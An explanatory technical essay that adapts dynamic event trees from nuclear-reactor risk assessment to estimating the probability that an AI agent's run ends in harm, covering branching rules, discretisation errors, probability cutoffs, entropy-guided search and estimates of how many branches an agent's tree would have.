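# Dynamic event trees for AI agents with open-ended actions

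## What a dynamic event tree does, and what an agent changes

A dynamic event tree is a tree of accident sequences that grows while a simulator runs. Wherever chance enters the simulated accident, the simulation splits into copies, and each copy continues with one possible outcome and its probability. Nuclear engineers use these trees to estimate how often an initial fault, such as a loss of electrical power, ends in damage to the reactor. The technique extends the ordinary event tree, a standard tool of probabilistic risk assessment that estimates the probability of a rare disaster by breaking it into smaller events and combining their probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, identify the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale application of event trees to a complex engineered system.

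AI agents raise the same kind of question. An agent is a language model that uses tools step by step and receives the result of each step. An agent working on a company's servers will nearly always finish its task, but it will occasionally delete the wrong thing. To estimate how often this happens, an analyst could grow a tree of what the agent might do, merge the tree's branches until it is small enough to compute, or skip the tree and run the agent many times. The choice depends on a few details of how the trees work.

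### The ordinary tree

An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a flood or an earthquake, and moves from left to right through a series of nodes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a 2019 manual chapter on dam and levee safety, uses each node to represent something uncertain and the branches leaving it to represent the possible outcomes. The outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so their probabilities sum to one. The last branch on a path leads to an end state, the condition in which the sequence stops.

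A node is often a yes-or-no question. For internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of an embankment, the manual uses six in sequence: whether a flaw exists, whether erosion starts, continues and progresses, whether attempts to stop it fail, and whether the dam breaches. The probability on each branch is conditional on everything to its left, so an engineer estimating the chance that erosion continues must assume that the flaw exists and erosion has started, however unlikely both may be.

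The manual's numerical example has paths of three branches. A flood falls in one of two bands of water level, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. In the first band, the dam fails in one way with probability 0.2%, fails in another way with probability 0.1%, and otherwise holds. People downstream are then in one of two exposure situations, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The path through the first flood band, the first failure and the first exposure has probability 0.9 × 0.002 × 0.6, or 0.108%. The other three failure paths from that band have probabilities of 0.072%, 0.054% and 0.036%, so the four total 0.27%. In the second band, the dam is more likely to fail, and the four failure paths add another 0.08%, which brings the total for all harmful end states to 0.35%. The analyst only has to multiply along paths and add across them.

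Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* lists two weaknesses of ordinary event trees: the analyst sets the order of events in advance, and the tree does not explicitly capture their timing. Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir (2016), in *Multiple Simulators in the ADAPT Framework*, illustrate a workaround for timing with an operator who may act late. The analyst draws separate nodes for "acted before two hours", "acted between two and three hours" and "acted after three hours". But the analyst has to guess these cut-points, and the physics of the accident ought to determine when a delay starts to matter. An ordinary tree also leaves out any effect of the plant's state on the likelihood of the next event. It gives a pipe the same failure probability at normal pressure and at twice that pressure unless the analyst separates the two cases.

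### Letting the simulator place the branches

In a dynamic event tree, a simulation of the physics determines the order and timing of events. *RAVEN* (Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues, 2013) describes one that Idaho National Laboratory built around RELAP-7, a code that computes the flow of water and heat through a reactor. The analysis starts with a single simulation, which runs from just after the initiating event until it triggers one of the analyst's branching rules. There are three kinds of rule.

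A threshold rule fires when a simulated quantity, or the cumulative probability attached to it, passes a set value. A demand rule fires when the plant needs a component that may not respond, such as a relief valve that has to open. A time rule fires at a moment the analyst has chosen. When any rule fires, the simulator saves the plant's current state in a restart file, and the controlling program queues one new job for each possible outcome. Each job resumes from the saved state with a different outcome, such as the valve being open or stuck shut. The simulator therefore computes the branches' shared history only once.

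A demonstration accident in the same report shows how the probability is divided among branches. The plant has lost its AC power, the core is heating up, and a crew is repairing a diesel generator. Alfonsi and colleagues gave the repair time a normal distribution with a mean of 800 seconds and a standard deviation of 200 (they sped the accident up to keep the simulation short), and they branched at nine levels of cumulative probability, from 10% to 90%. At the 10% level, about 544 seconds into the distribution, the simulation splits into a copy in which the generator is repaired, with probability 0.1, and a copy in which it is not, with probability 0.9. At the 20% level, about 632 seconds, the unrepaired copy splits again, and a ninth of its 0.9, or 0.1 of the total, goes to a new copy in which the generator is repaired. The nine levels reduce a continuous range of repair times to ten outcomes.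 RELAP-7 computes the temperature of the cladding, the metal sheath around the fuel, in each copy. The simulation therefore determines whether the cladding fails before power returns, so analysts don't have to set that order by hand.

The method requires little of the simulator. ADAPT, for example, is a program from Sandia and Ohio State University that drives other people's simulators. According to *Conditional Tree Reduction in the ADAPT Framework*, by Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, a simulator used with ADAPT must stop when it reaches a branching condition, indicate which condition stopped it, and restart from that point with changed parameters.

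Each copy runs until it reaches an end state. *Improving Visualization of Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Simulations for Risk Insight Extraction* (Thibeault, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree of 2,052 scenarios for a sodium-cooled reactor whose power rises out of control. A scenario ends when the cladding melts, when the pool of coolant gets too hot, or when 24 simulated hours have passed without either. Of these scenarios, 1,088 last the full 24 hours and the other 964 end in failure. Each scenario has its own probability, and some have almost none, so the fact that 47% of scenarios fail doesn't mean the chance of failure is 47%. In an example from Jankovsky and colleagues, 24 of a tree's 120 end states together held 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total probability. Codes may also end a branch early if its probability falls below a set cutoff.

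### The agent loop and the probability sought

An agent also proceeds in steps, each of which involves chance. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it a prompt that contains the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, such as an instruction to list the files in a folder. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a final message.

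A run is one complete execution of this loop, from the start to an end state. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a sequence: an initial context, the model's first output, the environment's first response, the second output, the second response, and so on to the last step. A prefix is the part of that sequence up to a given step. Bolin points out that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the text so far contains everything the model receives at the next step. (Once a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and the model works from that list.) One part of the agent's saved state is therefore text, and the other is the environment, the files and databases that its earlier actions have changed.

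The randomness comes mainly from sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a short piece of text), and the software draws one. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much difference these draws make. They ran three models in two agent programs, ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks, at two settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how random the draw is. In the resulting 60,000 runs, those on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different strategies. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which in theory always selects the most likely token. One model at that setting solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks across its ten passes. The causes of this remaining variation include rounding in parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests.

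A prefix, then, does not determine what follows it. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took finished runs in which an agent plays a doctor, cut each one off just before the diagnosis and sampled that last turn ten more times. Depending on the model, between 17% and 34% of the runs were ambiguous, meaning that the same history led to a correct diagnosis in some of the ten draws and a wrong one in others, with neither outcome dominant. This ambiguity limits how well the outcome can be predicted from the history. The paper found no comparable limit in two benchmarks where the state of the environment determines the score, and many harms that agents can do, such as deleting a database, are also changes to the state of the environment. But even a history that settles the next step may leave open what happens ten steps later, so each prefix needs a probability of harm rather than a verdict.

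The quantity to estimate is the probability that a run of a given agent, on a given task in a given environment, ends in a defined harm. Call it p. In symbols it is the dam calculation over again:

P(run) = product over all steps of P(output | prefix) × P(response | prefix, output)

p = sum of P(run) over all harmful runs

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent solves a task in a single attempt, which is the benign counterpart of p. The analyst has to define harm beforehand, in terms that somebody can check against the environment or the record of the run. Harm can occur well before the final message, and the run reaches an end state at that point, much as the reactor simulation stops when the cladding melts.

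Because p is defined for a given agent, on a given task in a given environment, pooled results can mix different values of p. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests agents on simulated computer networks, and in one exercise it ran seven models on two networks, for 122 runs in all. That is about nine runs for each of the fourteen combinations of model and network, and each combination has its own p. Even a small p matters at scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. At a million runs a day, a p of 1 in 100,000 means ten harmful runs daily.

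Besides p, a tree shows the order and timing of events and the point at which a safeguard acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent tidying up a test database connects to the live one by mistake in 2% of runs. In 5% of those it issues a delete command, and a human reviewer who must approve such commands wrongly approves one in ten. That path has probability 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. In another 1% of the mistaken connections the agent runs a maintenance script that happens to empty the tables, and no reviewer sees it, which gives 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000. Counting harmful runs would give only the total, about 3 in 10,000. The tree also shows that the reviewer acts only on the smaller path, so even a perfect reviewer would prevent only a third of the harmful runs, while a check at the moment of connection would act on both paths. Timing matters too, because an alarm that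 takes ten minutes to reach an operator will be in time to stop a slow data leak but not a fast one.

### A valve and a command

Sandia National Laboratories' *ADAPT* describes a program designed for use beyond nuclear power, on any problem that meets three conditions: an event tree can represent it, a computer code can capture how events progress, and that code can stop after designated events and restart with changed input. An agent in a test environment largely meets the last two, because its loop already pauses after every output and its history is text that anyone can edit. The difficult condition is the first, representing the problem as an event tree.

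Thibeault and colleagues list every branch event for their reactor in one table. The emergency system inserts the control rods or fails to, and stops the primary pump or fails to. The secondary pump improves, degrades or stays the same. Because all of these outcomes are listed before the simulation starts, a program can make one copy of the simulation for each outcome without missing any.

An agent's next command doesn't come from a fixed list. The shell tool in Codex, as Bolin describes it, requires only one field, the command, and the model can fill it with any text, including a program it has just written. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formally defines the set of possible actions as a subset of all the text the model can output. Designers could restrict an agent to a fixed menu of actions, but according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning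 In Large Language Models* (2026), this limits planning in open-ended settings, and writing an exhaustive menu takes an impractical amount of human effort. Each possible command has a probability, and these probabilities sum to one, but nobody can list all the commands.

Reactor trees already contain things nobody can list in full. Repair times are continuous, and a control room operator can do far more than a table allows, so the analyst imposes a list in both cases. This is fairly safe for repair times because similar times have similar effects. A generator that returns after 540 seconds leaves the plant in much the same condition as one that returns after 550. With commands, a stray space in a delete command can change its target from one folder to the whole disk, while two scripts with hardly a word in common may do exactly the same thing. The operator is a closer parallel to an agent.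 Thibeault and colleagues reduce the operator's choices to a few alternatives, such as whether to trip the pumps at high temperature. That reduction is plausible because a control room has a limited set of controls and the crew follows procedures, whereas an agent with a shell works under much looser limits.

Jackson and colleagues make this complaint more generally, writing that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify and specify failure modes in advance, an assumption that fits poorly with language models in open-ended environments. Event trees are still used in work on AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes them among its techniques for building scenarios, in which a sequence of causal steps links a hazard to a harm. The analyst chooses those steps and can keep them broad, whereas a dynamic tree has to take its steps from the running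 system, which produces specific commands.

The analyst can add a branch for "anything else" so that the probabilities again sum to one, but the simulator cannot continue from that branch because a copy needs a specific command to execute. Whichever command the analyst picks will represent many others, some harmless and some not.

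## How reactor analyses keep the tree small

A reactor accident can unfold in more ways than any computer could simulate, because a repair can take any length of time and a metal tube can fail at any temperature within a range. Analysts keep the tree to a workable size by dividing continuous ranges into a few bins, ending a history once its outcome is physically determined, stopping branches whose probability has become very small, and concentrating computing time on branches whose outcome is still in doubt. Idaho National Laboratory's 2013 simulation of a blackout, run with its RAVEN program, used only bins and physical stopping rules, which reduced a quarter of a million possible combinations to 290 simulated histories.

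### The blackout case

The generator repair described above is part of a larger accident. An external event damages the plant's main 138-kilovolt power line and the switchyard that links the plant to a 69-kilovolt auxiliary line. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat. The diesel generators fail to start, the cooling systems lose power, and the core heats up. One crew then repairs two of the three diesel generators while another works on the switchyard, and the plant's owner restores the main line. The generators, the switchyard or the main line can each power the auxiliary cooling system, which lowers the core temperature.

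Alfonsi and colleagues treated five quantities as uncertain and gave each one a probability distribution and a set of thresholds.

| Uncertain quantity | Distribution | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Repair time of the first generator | Normal, mean 800 s, standard deviation 200 s, after 100 s for the crew to gather | 9 |
| Repair time of the second generator, as a fraction of the first | Uniform, 0.5 to 1 | 9 |
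| Repair time of the switchyard | Normal, mean 1,400 s, standard deviation 400 s, after 400 s to assess the damage | 9 |
| Restoration time of the main line | Normal, mean 2,000 s, standard deviation 500 s | 9 |
| Temperature at which the cladding fails | Triangular, 1,255 K to 1,700 K, peak at 1,478 K | 24 |

Nine thresholds give ten bins, and 24 give 25, so a full grid covering every combination of bins would take 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 25 = 250,000 simulations. The tree had 593 branches, which formed 290 complete histories, or about one for every 860 simulations in the full grid.

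A branch in this count is a stretch of simulation between two splits, and a complete history is a chain of branches from the initial event to an outcome. If every split is two-way, a tree with 290 histories has 289 splits and 579 branches, close to the actual 593. The analysis therefore simulated about two new branches per complete history.

### Bins and their errors

Bins introduce error, and the splitting rule makes the tree restore power a little late. In the branch for the fastest tenth of repairs, the first generator returns at the 544-second threshold, although every repair in that tenth would have finished by then.

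The same rule makes the cladding survive slightly too long, because a failure branch starts only when the temperature reaches the top of a bin, even if the cladding would have failed at a lower temperature inside it. This error makes damage less likely, whereas late power makes it more likely, but the two errors may not cancel. Both shrink as the bins become narrower.

Analysts in the oil and gas industry face the same trade-off, because each endpoint of a decision tree may require a run of a slow reservoir simulator. Bickel, Lake and Lehman (2011), in *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean*, compare ways of replacing a continuous quantity with a few points. If a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an obvious replacement is three equally likely branches at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This gives the right average, but the variance, which measures spread,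 is 1/24 instead of 1/12, an error of 50%.

The same thing happens whenever a tree represents each bin by its average, because this removes the variation within the bin. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, trace the general result to a 1983 paper by Miller and Rice.

Carefully placed points do much better. Three points at roughly the 11th, 50th and 89th percentiles, with weights of 0.278, 0.444 and 0.278, reproduce the mean and variance of the uniform quantity and three further measures of its shape. Bickel and colleagues found that the best methods of this kind estimated averages as accurately as tens of thousands of random draws. They caution that points chosen to match a distribution's general shape may still give the wrong probability of exceeding a particular value.

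A reactor analyst wants to know the probability that the cladding gets hotter than it can stand, so the thresholds have to be closely spaced where failures begin. In the RAVEN case, six of the 24 cladding thresholds cover the weakest 5% of cladding, which fails at comparatively low temperatures, and the other 18 follow at even steps of 5%. An analyst who doubts this choice can halve the width of the bins, grow the tree again and check whether the failure probability changes, though this adds many more branches.

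### Stopping when the physics settles the outcome

In the blackout case, the cladding heats up until it reaches its failure temperature or the auxiliary cooling returns. Either event determines the outcome of the history, and most of the 250,000 cells in the grid differ only in what would have happened afterwards.

Suppose the generators return before the switchyard, the main line or the cladding has reached its first threshold. Those three quantities then never trigger a split, so one simulated history covers every combination of their bins, which is 10 × 10 × 25, or 2,500 cells. Histories in which power returns late take more computation, because the cladding passes one temperature threshold after another as it heats up, and each one splits off a new failure branch.

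The outcome also depends on fewer quantities than the grid includes. Four of the five uncertain quantities affect the outcome only by changing when cooling returns. The source of the electricity, whether a diesel generator or the main line, makes no difference to the core. Alfonsi and colleagues could therefore plot every history on a chart by its recovery time and failure temperature. Failures occupy one region of the chart and successes the other. They drew the boundary between the regions, which they call the limit surface, with a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds a dividing line between two classes of points.

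Stopping a scenario early loses no accuracy if nothing that happens later could change its outcome. This is true once the cladding has failed. It is true of restored cooling in this model only because none of the five uncertain quantities can cause another loss of power. Stopping at a time limit is less reliable. In the sodium-reactor tree described earlier, counting the scenarios that reached the 24-hour limit as safe assumes that nothing would have gone wrong afterward.

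The blackout case was a demonstration with a simplified plant model and a speeded-up accident, and its result should carry limited weight. Alfonsi and colleagues claim that the tree needed much less computing time than random sampling, but they give no timings. They also don't give comparable failure probabilities for the two methods, so the case is better evidence that a tree can be small than that its results are accurate.

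The tree may not stay small on larger problems either. Parhizkar (2022), in *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reviews the main simulation codes and calls RAVEN's approach very powerful at small scale. In complex systems, however, the number of combinations of uncertain parameters grows exponentially, and she concludes that exploring them with good confidence generally takes too much computation even for large computers. Each new variable with nine thresholds multiplies the size of the grid by ten. The tree grows more slowly than the grid if histories still end early, or if the new variable acts through something the tree already tracks. For example, a fourth source of power would act through the recovery time. A variable that affects the accident in some other way adds another dimension to the chart.

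### Stopping improbable branches

When physical rules leave too many branches, many codes add a probability cutoff. Sometimes the cutoff barely affects the result. In the example from Jankovsky and colleagues, a cutoff that removed only the 24 nearly impossible end states would have made no practical difference.

Alfonsi and colleagues nonetheless warn against cutoffs in trees with many branches. The probabilities of all the branches sum to one, so each branch becomes less probable as their number grows, and a cutoff may stop a large share of them before they reach an outcome. In the blackout case, the most probable cell in the full grid has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 5 in a million, so a cutoff at 10 in a million would discard all 250,000 cells, including every failure. The tree divides the same accident into only 290 histories, with an average probability of 1/290,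 or about 0.34%, so the same cutoff would keep most of the probability.

A cutoff that looks strict in a coarse tree can thus remove every branch of a finely divided one. This matters for an agent whose next command can take countless forms. To keep the total probability intact, Alfonsi and colleagues did not let RAVEN's users enter a cutoff directly. Users must instead limit the tree by the length of the simulated period or by physical conditions such as a maximum cladding temperature.

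Other developers accepted the risk. Parhizkar describes SCAIS, a safety assessment code that eliminates some branches because they are improbable. She also notes that the dynamic logical methodology (DYLAM), which generates the possible paths from an initial event, underestimates the probability of failure because of its cutoffs. An underestimate is to be expected, since any stopped branch might have ended in damage, and an analyst who counts only the damage in completed histories in effect treats the stopped branches as safe.

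Recording what the cutoff removed makes the error visible. Nejad, Parhizkar and Mosleh (2021), in *Simulation Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SIMPRA)*, describe a method that keeps this record. Its scheduler, which manages the simulation, can grow the tree depth-first. It follows one branch to an end state, then steps back to the previous branch point and runs the next branch from there. When no branches remain at that point, it steps back again, until it has covered the whole tree.

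The user also sets a probability limit. Once a branch's probability falls below the limit, the scheduler stops simulating the branch and adds its probability to a running total called the truncated probability. Nejad and colleagues want this total to stay low because a high total may introduce significant error into the estimate.

They don't specify how low, but a simple bound shows what the number has to be compared with. Let D be the total probability of the completed histories that ended in damage, and T the truncated probability. The true probability of damage, p, must then satisfy

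D ≤ p ≤ D + T

The lower end is the value of p if every stopped branch would have been safe, and the upper end is its value if every one would have ended in damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 2 in 100,000. If T is 1 in a million, p lies between 2.0 and 2.1 in 100,000, so the cutoff adds little uncertainty. If T is 1 in 1,000, p could be as high as about 50 times D. For a failure this rare, truncating even 0.1% of the probability leaves p very uncertain.

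Dividing D by 1 − T, which scales the completed histories up to account for all the probability, corrects the estimate only if the stopped branches end in damage as often as the completed ones. That is doubtful in an accident tree, because a branch often becomes improbable after several safety systems fail in a row, and such a branch is more likely than most to end in damage. Running more simulations at the same cutoff doesn't help either, because the scheduler will stop the same branches again. The analyst has to lower the cutoff and simulate the extra branches, or use a method that moves the probability of stopped branches onto surviving ones.

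### Spending effort where the outcome is in doubt

SIMPRA can also explore a tree that is too large to complete. At a branch point, the scheduler can choose a direction instead of following every branch. It chooses partly at random, according to the probabilities of the branches, and partly by how important the events are and how much the analyst can expect to learn from the simulation. Nejad and colleagues call this expected learning the expected entropy gain.

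They judge importance from engineering knowledge, using a component called the planner. Before any simulation, the analyst lists the system's parts, which parts each function needs, and how the system can move between states. In the paper's example of an Earth observation satellite, the parts include a computer, an antenna, a transmitter and software. The states include collecting data, sending it to the ground, waiting, and a safe mode that the satellite enters when data collection goes wrong. The planner uses this outline to assemble scenarios that lead to an unwanted state, and the scheduler gives the important ones priority. These scenarios may be incomplete or wrong, so after a number of runs the planner suggests scenarios to add and impossible ones to remove.

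Nejad and colleagues do not define entropy gain in that paper, but statisticians who estimate the failure probabilities of expensive simulations use a precise version of entropy. If q is the current estimate of the probability that a case ends in failure, the entropy is

entropy = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.33 at q = 0.1 and 0.06 at q = 0.01, and it is zero when the outcome is certain. The entropy gain of a simulation is the amount by which its result should reduce this uncertainty. A simulation adds little when the analyst can already predict its result and adds the most when both outcomes are equally likely. This explains two of the goals that Nejad and colleagues set for the scheduler, which are to guide the simulation toward the greatest uncertainty and to avoid regions known to lead to a single end state.

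The cases with q near one half lie along the boundary between success and failure. In the blackout case, most of the tree's histories also lay close to that boundary, whereas random samples would have spread evenly across the chart. Alfonsi and colleagues present this as an advantage of the dynamic event tree over random sampling. Their demonstration did not steer the simulator toward the boundary, and they left an adaptive version of the tree to future work. The clustering probably comes from the branching rule. A failure branch starts only when the cladding temperature reaches a threshold, and at that moment the temperature reached equals the failure temperature, which defines the boundary.

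Research in statistics shows more clearly than the reactor reports how many simulator runs steering can save. Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, replace most runs of a simulator with a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little computation, predicts the simulator's output and gives a margin of error. They first run the simulator at points that help to locate the failure boundary, and they update the surrogate after each run. On a test function with two inputs and a budget of 150 runs, this search quickly improved the estimate of the failure probability but then stalled, and the estimate was about as good after 100 runs as after all 150.

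Booth and Renganathan therefore stop the search when the estimate settles. They then draw a very large random sample of inputs from the real distribution, predict each outcome with the surrogate, and use the remaining simulator runs on the inputs whose predictions have the highest entropy. The first stage may probe parts of the boundary that rarely occur in practice, where mistakes barely affect the failure probability. The second stage corrects the surrogate where real cases fall. One of their test functions has six inputs and a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. They allowed 600 runs for it, whereas random sampling would need nearly ten million to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the estimate. Across their benchmarks, the two-stage method beat both continuing the boundary search and a form of importance sampling that uses a surrogate.

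Steering can miss some failures when a system can fail in several unrelated ways. In *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021) compared ways of choosing a surrogate's training points on a function with six separate failure regions. Surrogates trained on 200 evenly scattered points often missed some of the regions. Surrogates that started from 30 scattered points and chose the next 170 by entropy correctly identified most of the failures. Entropy did better, but it can rank a region as uncertain only if the surrogate has some sign that failure is possible there. Cole and colleagues therefore stress that a search must keep exploring to find every region.

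Ordinary cases give few such signs. Booth and Renganathan also tried to train a surrogate from the outset on random draws from the real distribution, adding uncertain cases as they went, but could not get reasonable results. Nearly all the initial draws came from common, safe conditions, and the cases added later did not make up for this. A tree that favours probable branches has the same problem, because it gives the most information about accidents that end well.

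These methods also depend on the simulator always giving the same result once the uncertain inputs are fixed. Every point then has a definite outcome, and the boundary is a sharp line. An agent can reach different endings from the same history, as the medical runs in the previous section did, so the analyst would need repeated runs from one point just to estimate q there.

To guard against missed failures, SIMPRA gives every scenario some chance of being simulated, including those the planner rates as unimportant. Nejad and colleagues expect that, with enough guided runs, the simulation will reach every sequence of interest, but their satellite example does not test this. The planner also needs a list of components, each of which either works or fails. Satellite designers have such a list from the start, but an agent that writes its own commands has nothing comparable.

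## Count an agent's branches and test a cutoff on them

An analyst can estimate how many branches an agent's tree would have, even though nobody can list every command the agent might write. The estimate depends on whether the tree splits at every token the model writes, at every choice of tool, or only among the choices the model is reasonably likely to make. These counts differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and even the smallest is too large for a probability cutoff to handle in most long runs.

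### Tokens and tools

A language model writes its actions one token at a time, so the finest possible tree splits at every token. GPT-2 Small chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this allows roughly 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, which is about the length of a short shell command.

They use this figure to explain why nobody can compute the exact probability of harm from a given prefix. Call that probability g. It obeys a simple rule:

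g(prefix) = sum over all possible next tokens of P(token | prefix) × g(prefix + token)

Each g on the right requires its own sum, and so on to the end of the run. With n tokens left, the full sum covers up to 50,257ⁿ continuations. Before the first token, g equals p, so computing p exactly requires summing over the whole tree.

A tree that splits only when the agent picks a tool has far fewer branches at each point, since real agents tend to use a few dozen kinds of step at most. But if an agent has 10 tools and any tool can follow any other, a 60-step run still has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of tools. The RAVEN blackout tree avoided this growth because most of its 250,000 combinations differed only in what happened after the outcome was certain. A search or an edit rarely makes an agent's outcome certain, and the agent can do either again at the next step, so few branches end early.

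A tree also needs a probability for every branch. This is easy to compute when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. In *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which compares language models with people on interactive psychology tasks, each action is a single integer and the model writes no reasoning first. The probability of an action is the probability of that integer's token, rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid actions sum to one. When an agent reasons in text before it acts, no single token gives the probability of an action. The probability that it calls a delete tool, for example, is a sum over every piece of reasoning that could lead to the call and every way of writing the call.

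### Counting only the likely runs

Most of the 10⁶⁰ tool sequences will never occur. Entropy, which the previous section used for outcomes with two possibilities, also measures how widely probability spreads over a longer list. For an agent's actions, *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) uses the standard formula in bits:

H = −sum over actions of p(action) × log₂ p(action)

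Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict. Ten equally likely tools have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and 2 to the power 3.32 is 10. If the agent instead picks one tool with probability 0.9 and the other nine share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy drops to 0.79 bits, which is equivalent to about 1.7 equally likely options.

Options multiply from step to step, so their bits add up, and the effective number of runs is 2 to the power of the total bits. For the agent whose favourite option has a probability of 0.9 at every step, 60 steps give about 47 bits, or roughly 160 trillion effective runs.

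This count also indicates how improbable an ordinary run is. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) relies on a theorem that links the two for generated text. As a text grows longer, the average negative log-probability of its tokens approaches the average entropy of the distributions the model sampled them from. The same happens with the invented agent, which departs from its favourite tool about six times in 60 steps. Any particular run with six departures has a probability of 0.9⁵⁴ × (0.1/9)⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion.

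In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each message in real records to a coarse label, such as "search", "edit" or "execute". They then estimated, in bits, how uncertain the next label is given the previous three. Multiplying their figures by 60 gives the total bits for a 60-step run, and 2 raised to that total is the effective number of such runs.

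| Records | Bits per step | Effective runs over 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, 2,000 software-repair runs | 0.79 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mind2Web, 500 demonstrations of web tasks | 0.68 | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| SWE-smith, 500 software-repair runs | 0.55 | 8.6 × 10⁹ |

The SWE-agent labels carry 2.16 bits each without context and 1.06 bits when the previous label is known. The invented agent whose most likely branch has probability 0.9 has almost exactly the same entropy as the SWE-agent records, so it's a reasonable stand-in for a real agent at this level of detail.

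The estimates are rough, though. In the web data, the figure rises from 0.74 to 0.79 bits when the context grows from one label to two. Extra context cannot make a step less predictable on average, so the rise reflects error in the estimates. An error of 0.05 bits per step changes the count over 60 steps by a factor of eight. Cho and colleagues also pooled many tasks, so part of the uncertainty is about which task the agent has, and a single task might have fewer bits per step. Their labels leave out everything the agent types inside a command, and including it would raise the count by much more.

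Tool replies add bits of their own when they vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the full sum for a run:

H(run) = sum over steps of [H(action | history) + H(reply | history, action)]

The second term is zero only if a tool always gives the same reply to the same call in the same situation. An analyst cannot drop it and add up only the action entropies, because the histories already contain earlier replies. The same paper warns against reading entropy as a failure rate. A step with many equally good options has high entropy but may be safe, and a step where the agent almost always makes the same harmful choice has low entropy. The sum therefore estimates the size of the tree but not p.

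### Text inside the actions

An action includes the text passed to a tool as well as the tool's name. The shell tool described earlier accepts any text, so the text branches too. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured this with a "branching factor", which converts the entropy per token back into a number of options. On the science and engineering questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, six Llama-based models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35. At 1.23, ten tokens have about 8 effective forms, far fewer than 10⁴⁷, and a hundred tokens have about a billion.

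That billion includes many rewordings with the same effect. The branching factor also varies. It usually falls as a model continues its own text, but unexpected input raises it again. In a small test with a one-step agent, Yang, Li and Holtzman gave models a partial plan followed by feedback from the environment. The next step had a higher branching factor when the feedback reported an event that invalidated part of the plan than when everything had gone as expected, although the effect was weaker in models with heavier alignment training. A working agent receives such feedback all the time. The exam figures also come from settings that drop unlikely tokens, so they are a poor guide to rare behaviour.

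*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) found that, in agents' runs on software and web-search tasks, token entropy tends to spike at the start of an action and fall as the model writes the rest. Much of the choice therefore happens at the start of each action, which is a natural place for a tree to branch. The pattern was less distinct in the search tasks, where long web pages kept entropy high throughout.

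*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares how consistently agents repeat each part of an action. Six models each attempted 19 short tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, two runs of the same task scored an average of 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task contained an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, so a tree of tool names alone would be small, and including the arguments would make it much larger.

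Yagubyan's results offer some support for leaving out the arguments when counting branches, but they concern everyday success on tasks that need about two or three tool calls. Among model and task pairs, runs from the half with more consistent tool order were correct 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the other half. Consistency of arguments didn't predict correctness. But a wrong path in a delete command is a difference in arguments, and if it occurs once in 100,000 runs, it will have no visible effect on a correlation across 1,140 runs.

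### Actions missing from the list

An agent's possible actions are technically finite, because every system limits the length of an output, but this doesn't help in practice. The tree still needs the "anything else" branch described earlier, from which the simulator cannot continue. If this branch receives only 1% of the probability at each step, then over 60 steps it collects 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%, of all runs. To keep the total below 1 in 100,000, the listed actions would have to leave this branch less than about 2 in 10 million of the probability at each step.

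The analyst could build the list from records of the agent's work instead of guessing. Cho and colleagues give a formula for how many independent runs are enough to observe every transition between labels at least once:

N ≥ (1 / p_min) × ln(r / δ)

Here r is the number of transitions, p_min is the probability that the rarest one appears in a run, and δ is the accepted chance of missing at least one. For the 51 transitions in the SWE-agent data, with p_min at 1% and δ at 5%, the answer is 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in 1 run in 100,000, the answer is about 693,000. An analyst who can do that many runs can count the harmful ones directly.

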